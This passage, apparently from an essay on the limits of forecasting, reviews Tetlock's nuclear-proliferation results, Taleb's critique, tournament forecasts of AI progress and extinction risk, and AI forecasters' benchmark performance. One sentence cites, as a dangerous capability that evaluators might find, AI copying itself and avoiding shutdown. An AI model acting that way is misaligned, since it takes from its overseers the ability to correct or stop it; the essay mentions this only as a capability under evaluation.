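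Specialists were more accurate than other forecasters on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. Over 25 years, specialists scored about 0.05, while someone who predicted no change anywhere would have scored 0.12. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others, so they weren't just raising more alarms. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, with specialists scoring 0.097 and the others 0.092. Error also grew two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

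*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), measures how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case that happens than to one that does not. Guessing would score 0.5. On nuclear weapons, specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 for 5-year forecasts to 0.97 for 25-year forecasts, while other forecasters' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

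### Luck, easy questions and altered histories

To test whether the specialists had been lucky in how history turned out, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts against histories that nearly happened. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly, because they had given this a 52 percent chance, while the others had given it 46 percent. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then acquired them too, the lead would have shrunk but not disappeared.

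Specialists had put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent, and the other forecasters had put it at 13 percent. A nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the groups' ranking by giving the specialists a much worse score. Rescoring the forecasts cannot show which group estimated that risk better.

Skeptics reply that the questions were easy because any newspaper reader could rule out Sweden acquiring nuclear weapons, and because the period was calm. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose the questions to make success possible. However, the specialists kept their lead when the comparison included only the countries that did go nuclear, or those plus Iran. Skeptics can still object that nuclear proliferation may be an isolated case of a predictable subject.

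Three political scientists published commentaries on why that pocket exists. Treisman (2024), in *What is predictable*, argues that expertise helps where causes are moderately regular, because everybody gets the answer right when they are too regular and nobody does when they are too irregular. Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same*, suspects that the non-specialists reasoned from one theory, that insecure states will arm themselves. The forecasts mostly fit her suggestion, since the non-specialists thought Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Egypt were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than the specialists did, and none of those countries acquired them.

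In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast thinks that outsiders underestimate how hard it is to build a nuclear bomb, and that border disputes require less technical knowledge. He also doubts that yes-or-no forecasts are the right kind to score. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to major war, but only if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so the prediction was never tested. In their response, Tetlock and colleagues accept that a government would rather know how sanctions would change Iran's chances of getting a bomb than what those chances are.

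They also admit that either side can currently explain away almost any result. Skeptics can call a success a fluke, and meliorists can blame a failure on poor training or an immature science. They propose that each side bet in advance on the size of the advantage that expertise gives, measured in standard deviations. In their example, a skeptic expects 0, give or take 0.1, and a meliorist expects 0.2, give or take 0.15. The proliferation result was 0.4. If we treat both bets as bell curves and the result as exact, it was about 800 times more likely on the meliorist's view. The border result, a disadvantage of 0.08, was about six times more likely on the skeptic's. Nobody made these bets beforehand, and with so few forecasters the exact ratios mean little. But the difference between the two results fits the meliorists' view that some things are predictable and others aren't. An ontological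 skeptic can still claim that borders are unpredictable, but has to give up the claim that nothing in politics is predictable 25 years ahead.

### Taleb and the rare extreme

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks the tournaments measure the wrong thing. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) distinguishes the probability of an event from the harm it does. A war can kill 200 people or a million, so a good estimate of the chance of "a war" is little help in estimating the expected number of deaths.

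Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put this in a formula. If P(x) is the probability that losses exceed x, then the expected loss from events above a threshold K is

K × P(K) + the integral of P(x) from K to infinity

A forecaster who knows P(K), the probability that a loss exceeds K, can calculate only the first term, K × P(K). Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a war kills more than a million people. The first term is then 10,000 deaths. In a common model of extreme events, P(x) shrinks in proportion to 1/x^α. If α is 2, the second term adds another 10,000 deaths. If α is 1.1, it adds 100,000, although the probability of passing a million is the same. When α is 1 or less, the sum is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues say that α is well below 1 for wars and pandemics. The true expectation is finite because deaths cannot exceed the world's population,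 but it still depends mostly on the rarest and worst cases.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had already replied to an earlier version of this attack in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They say they never meant to estimate the size of catastrophes, and they concede that the benefit of their methods should fall towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. But they argue that Taleb also needs probabilities, because society cannot prepare for every imaginable disaster, and deciding which ones to take seriously means judging how likely they are. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if warnings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 percent to 10. Taleb and colleagues ask in return what difference it would make to move the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 percent to 17.

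The choice of scoring rule also matters. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it 0.1 percent gets 0.998. These scores are almost the same, although the first forecaster thought the catastrophe ten times as likely. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at 4.6 and 6.9. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for extreme risks. Scoring still requires events, however, and there may be none for centuries for the worst risks, so the records cannot show whether the ontological skeptic is right about them.

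## What the distinction implies for forecasts about AI

Tetlock's distinction applies both to timeline forecasts, of when AI will be able to do something, and to risk forecasts, of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Researchers can score many timeline forecasts within a few years, but they cannot wait for the worst outcomes to score risk forecasts.

### Why forecasts of AI progress were too slow

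In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate. By 2025, 38 had known answers. The scores appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Tetlock is the institute's chief scientist. This table gives the probability, in percent, that each group assigned to the actual result on four tests of AI.

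| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

The same general improvement in language models raised all the scores, so the superforecasters' four errors were closer to a single mistake than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, their forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The superforecasters did not expect all technology to move slowly. They predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

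Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than rules that predicted no change or a continued trend, much like the experts in 2005. We can infer little about AI from this, because the institute attributes the result partly to slow-moving variables and to unlikely events that did not happen. On the four AI results, a no-change rule would probably have been even further off than the forecasters were.

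When everyone errs in the same direction, the cause may be a surprise that nobody could have foreseen. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts and those of experts and company leaders. He writes that AI began to improve faster after 2024, but that in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, so they were too low when the new trend continued.

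Surprise can excuse only a forecaster's first few misses. Someone who keeps guessing too low should raise the next forecast until it seems equally likely to be too high or too low. Forecasters seem not to have done this enough. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, as a monthly survey of 339 experts. In late 2025, LEAP asked about a test of hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so one lucky solution added almost seven percentage points, but luck alone hardly explains a four-year error.

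Some of the missing information existed inside AI companies. Todd found that their leaders were almost the only people who expected too much, and they overestimated progress only slightly. Advances they promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months. The leaders could see unreleased models, but they also had products to sell and might have been optimistic even without seeing those models.

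Todd also admits to a mistake in reasoning. On many tests, progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20. Anyone who reads the first rise as "two points" will expect a score of 10 percent to rise to 12 rather than 20. Todd had the data but misread them, which is the kind of error psychological skeptics emphasize, and he says his forecasts improved once he corrected it.

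Forecasts for a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 percent for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, on which the best AI scored 40.7. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62 percent and AI reached 82. Open Philanthropy's analysis of an earlier tournament found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and of AI publications. So people can predict some aspects of AI fairly well, and their errors are not all in the same direction.

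### AGI and the Millennium problems

The longer timelines are harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts gave a 25 percent chance that AGI would arrive in 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance that it would arrive in 2065 or earlier. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

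Those dates are conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. The experts' figures therefore imply a chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050, reaching 50 percent only in the late 2050s. Over nine months, panellists also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did. A forecaster who can foresee another such increase should make it now.

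One long-range question, about the Millennium Prize Problems, has already resolved. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and six were still unsolved in 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey from August and September of that year on the chance that AI would solve one of them or substantially help solve one. The median expert put the chance at 60 percent by 2040, according to Tetlock and Karger. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 4 percent in the first year.

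Todd counts one of the six as solved by AI in September 2026, about a year after the panel made its forecasts. He had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, and the median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had expected it around 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance of a solution that year. The panel's 60 percent was a decent forecast of whether it would happen, with a Brier score of 0.16, but the panel was wrong about when.

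The philosopher Karl Popper was an unusually pure ontological skeptic. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow, since anyone who could work out a discovery in advance would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history where it depends on new knowledge. Greater intelligence would not help, because a more intelligent predictor would make more advanced discoveries and could not foresee those either.

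However, one can predict that somebody will prove a theorem without knowing the proof. A forecaster in 2025 could have extrapolated from AI scores on hard mathematics and concluded that one of the six problems would probably be solved soon. Popper's defenders can answer that the date of a proof still depends on its content, because a problem might need an idea that is far out of reach. This is a good objection to predicting when one particular theorem will be proved, but a weaker objection to predicting when at least one of the six problems will be solved.

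### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps build better AI, progress has the increasing returns of Arthur's model, and small early differences can shift the dates by years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI's abilities double in the first year and that each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. Ten doublings then take about 6.5 years, compared with 10 years if every doubling takes a year, and almost 16 if each takes 10 percent longer than the last because the easy ideas run out. The second doubling arrives only about five weeks earlier or later than on the steady path, so the three paths look much alike at first.

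METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by the hours they would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in April 2026 the best AI completed 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success, and that the median expert on the panel expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This would fit the accelerating path, but it is not possible to tell from one jump whether the pace will keep rising, or whether AI's help with the research caused the jump. Shortages of computing power or good ideas could provide the negative feedback that Tetlock cites against the skeptics.

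AI companies can see how much AI speeds up their own research before outsiders can. Some of what looks unpredictable to outside forecasters is therefore already known to people at those companies. The rest may be unknown to everyone until the next few doublings have happened.

### Risks without a base rate

Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median expert put it at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. Superforecasters normally start from a base rate, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that the risk is low, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived. Forecasters therefore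 have to use the base rate of something that seems similar, and their estimate depends largely on what they choose.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate in 2023 between eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven doubters, most of them superforecasters. Participants forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the doubters' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The debate did not cause all of these small changes, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public.

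Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Nor does disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive, since both sides thought it about 90 percent likely by 2100. The doubters started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also differed over how far to trust arguments with many steps. If a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, someone who gives each a 72 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 20 percent, while someone who gives each 26 percent arrives at about 0.12 percent.

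The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer should shrink the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The groups mostly agreed about the next thousand years, with the doubters giving a 30 percent chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI and the worried group giving 40 percent.

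Two groups whose median forecasts differ by a factor of more than 150 on the same evidence cannot both be reasoning well, which favours the psychological skeptic. But the debate does not show which group is wrong. The larger tournament had the same result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite payments for persuasive arguments.

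The experts were more worried than superforecasters and did better on the four AI tests, but the institute found no evidence that this accuracy makes their extinction forecasts more trustworthy. Across participants, short-run accuracy had a correlation close to zero with every long-term risk estimate. With only 38 resolved questions, measurements of individual skill are noisy, so a modest link could have gone undetected. Skill at predicting test scores may also have little to do with skill at judging catastrophes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had themselves warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

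A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a forecast of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe leads governments to take precautions that cut the risk to 2 percent. If no catastrophe happens, the forecaster gets a worse score than someone who said 1 percent all along, even though 20 percent may have been accurate without the precautions. It would be better to ask how likely a catastrophe is if governments do nothing, but no one can score the answer once governments have acted.

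### Whether governments should use these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that policymakers should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar past cases, but there are none for extinction caused by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but there is no such theory of AI. That leaves subjective judgment, which in their view is guesswork expressed as a number. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions does little to justify the estimate, because it cannot show whether the forecaster overstates very small risks.

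One result from the tournament's researchers strongly supports the psychological skeptics. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude when the researchers asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. People with a real estimate in mind would give the same answer in both forms. Experts and superforecasters are probably more consistent, but the comparison did not include them.

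One reply is that governments cannot avoid judging the risk, since ignoring it means treating it as negligible. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers gave Taleb this answer, which shows that some judgment is necessary but doesn't make any particular number reliable. A more useful reply is that many decisions don't require much precision. With eight billion people alive, a 0.12 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of almost ten million lives, and a 20 percent chance means 1.6 billion. Testing models for dangerous abilities is justified at either figure, if it works. A long halt to AI development might be justified only at the higher figure, so the unreliability of the estimates matters a great deal for that decision. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

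Popper's argument is stronger against forecasts of AI danger than against forecasts of AI timelines, because the danger depends partly on safety methods that nobody has invented, and there is no long series of past successes to extrapolate. Forecasters can still say what they expect to happen if no such method appears.

### AI forecasters as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, think that forecasting has a high "irreducible error" and that human performance is already close to the limit. They therefore expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. If AI forecasters level off near the superforecasters, the limit seems to come from the unpredictability of the world, as Tetlock's ontological skeptics hold. If they pass the superforecasters easily, the psychological skeptics were right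 that part of the remaining error came from the human mind.

AI systems have at least caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It covers both data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading one, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

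Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although much of their accuracy comes from teamwork and updating. Many of the questions concern sports or weather records rather than new political situations. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

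Dominus (2026) followed up on that point in *The Copier Line* by testing 527 entries against the market prices. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored about 71. So most of those models' apparent skill on market questions came from seeing the price.

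A newer contest on the forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by having ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bot team trailed the professionals by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

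AI matching human forecasters would not by itself show which skeptics are right, because improving machines must pass through the human level whether or not they stop there. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on American football and 6 percent on film revenues. Reeves takes these small gains as a sign that little predictability remains to be found. A counterargument is that leagues deliberately keep their matches close with salary caps and drafts. Skilled forecasters improve on the Brier score of simple guessing by about 0.13 on Metaculus questions but by only 0.04 on football. Astral Codex Ten puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

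A machine that beats human forecasters by reading hundreds of sources in five minutes has more information, but it does not necessarily reason better. To separate the two effects, researchers could give people and machines identical evidence, or apply the method that Satopää and colleagues used to separate bias, noise and information. If machine accuracy stopped improving, the cause could be the unpredictability of the world or biases that machines share with people. AI systems learn from human writing, and the AI forecasters underestimated AI progress just as the superforecasters did.

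A computer game may offer a cleaner test. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying AI forecasts of *Freeciv*, a strategy game about the growth of civilisations. Researchers can restart the game from the same saved position as many times as they like and count how often each outcome follows. That gives them the true probability, as in the maze, so they could work out how much of a forecaster's error was unavoidable from that position and how much a better forecast would have removed.
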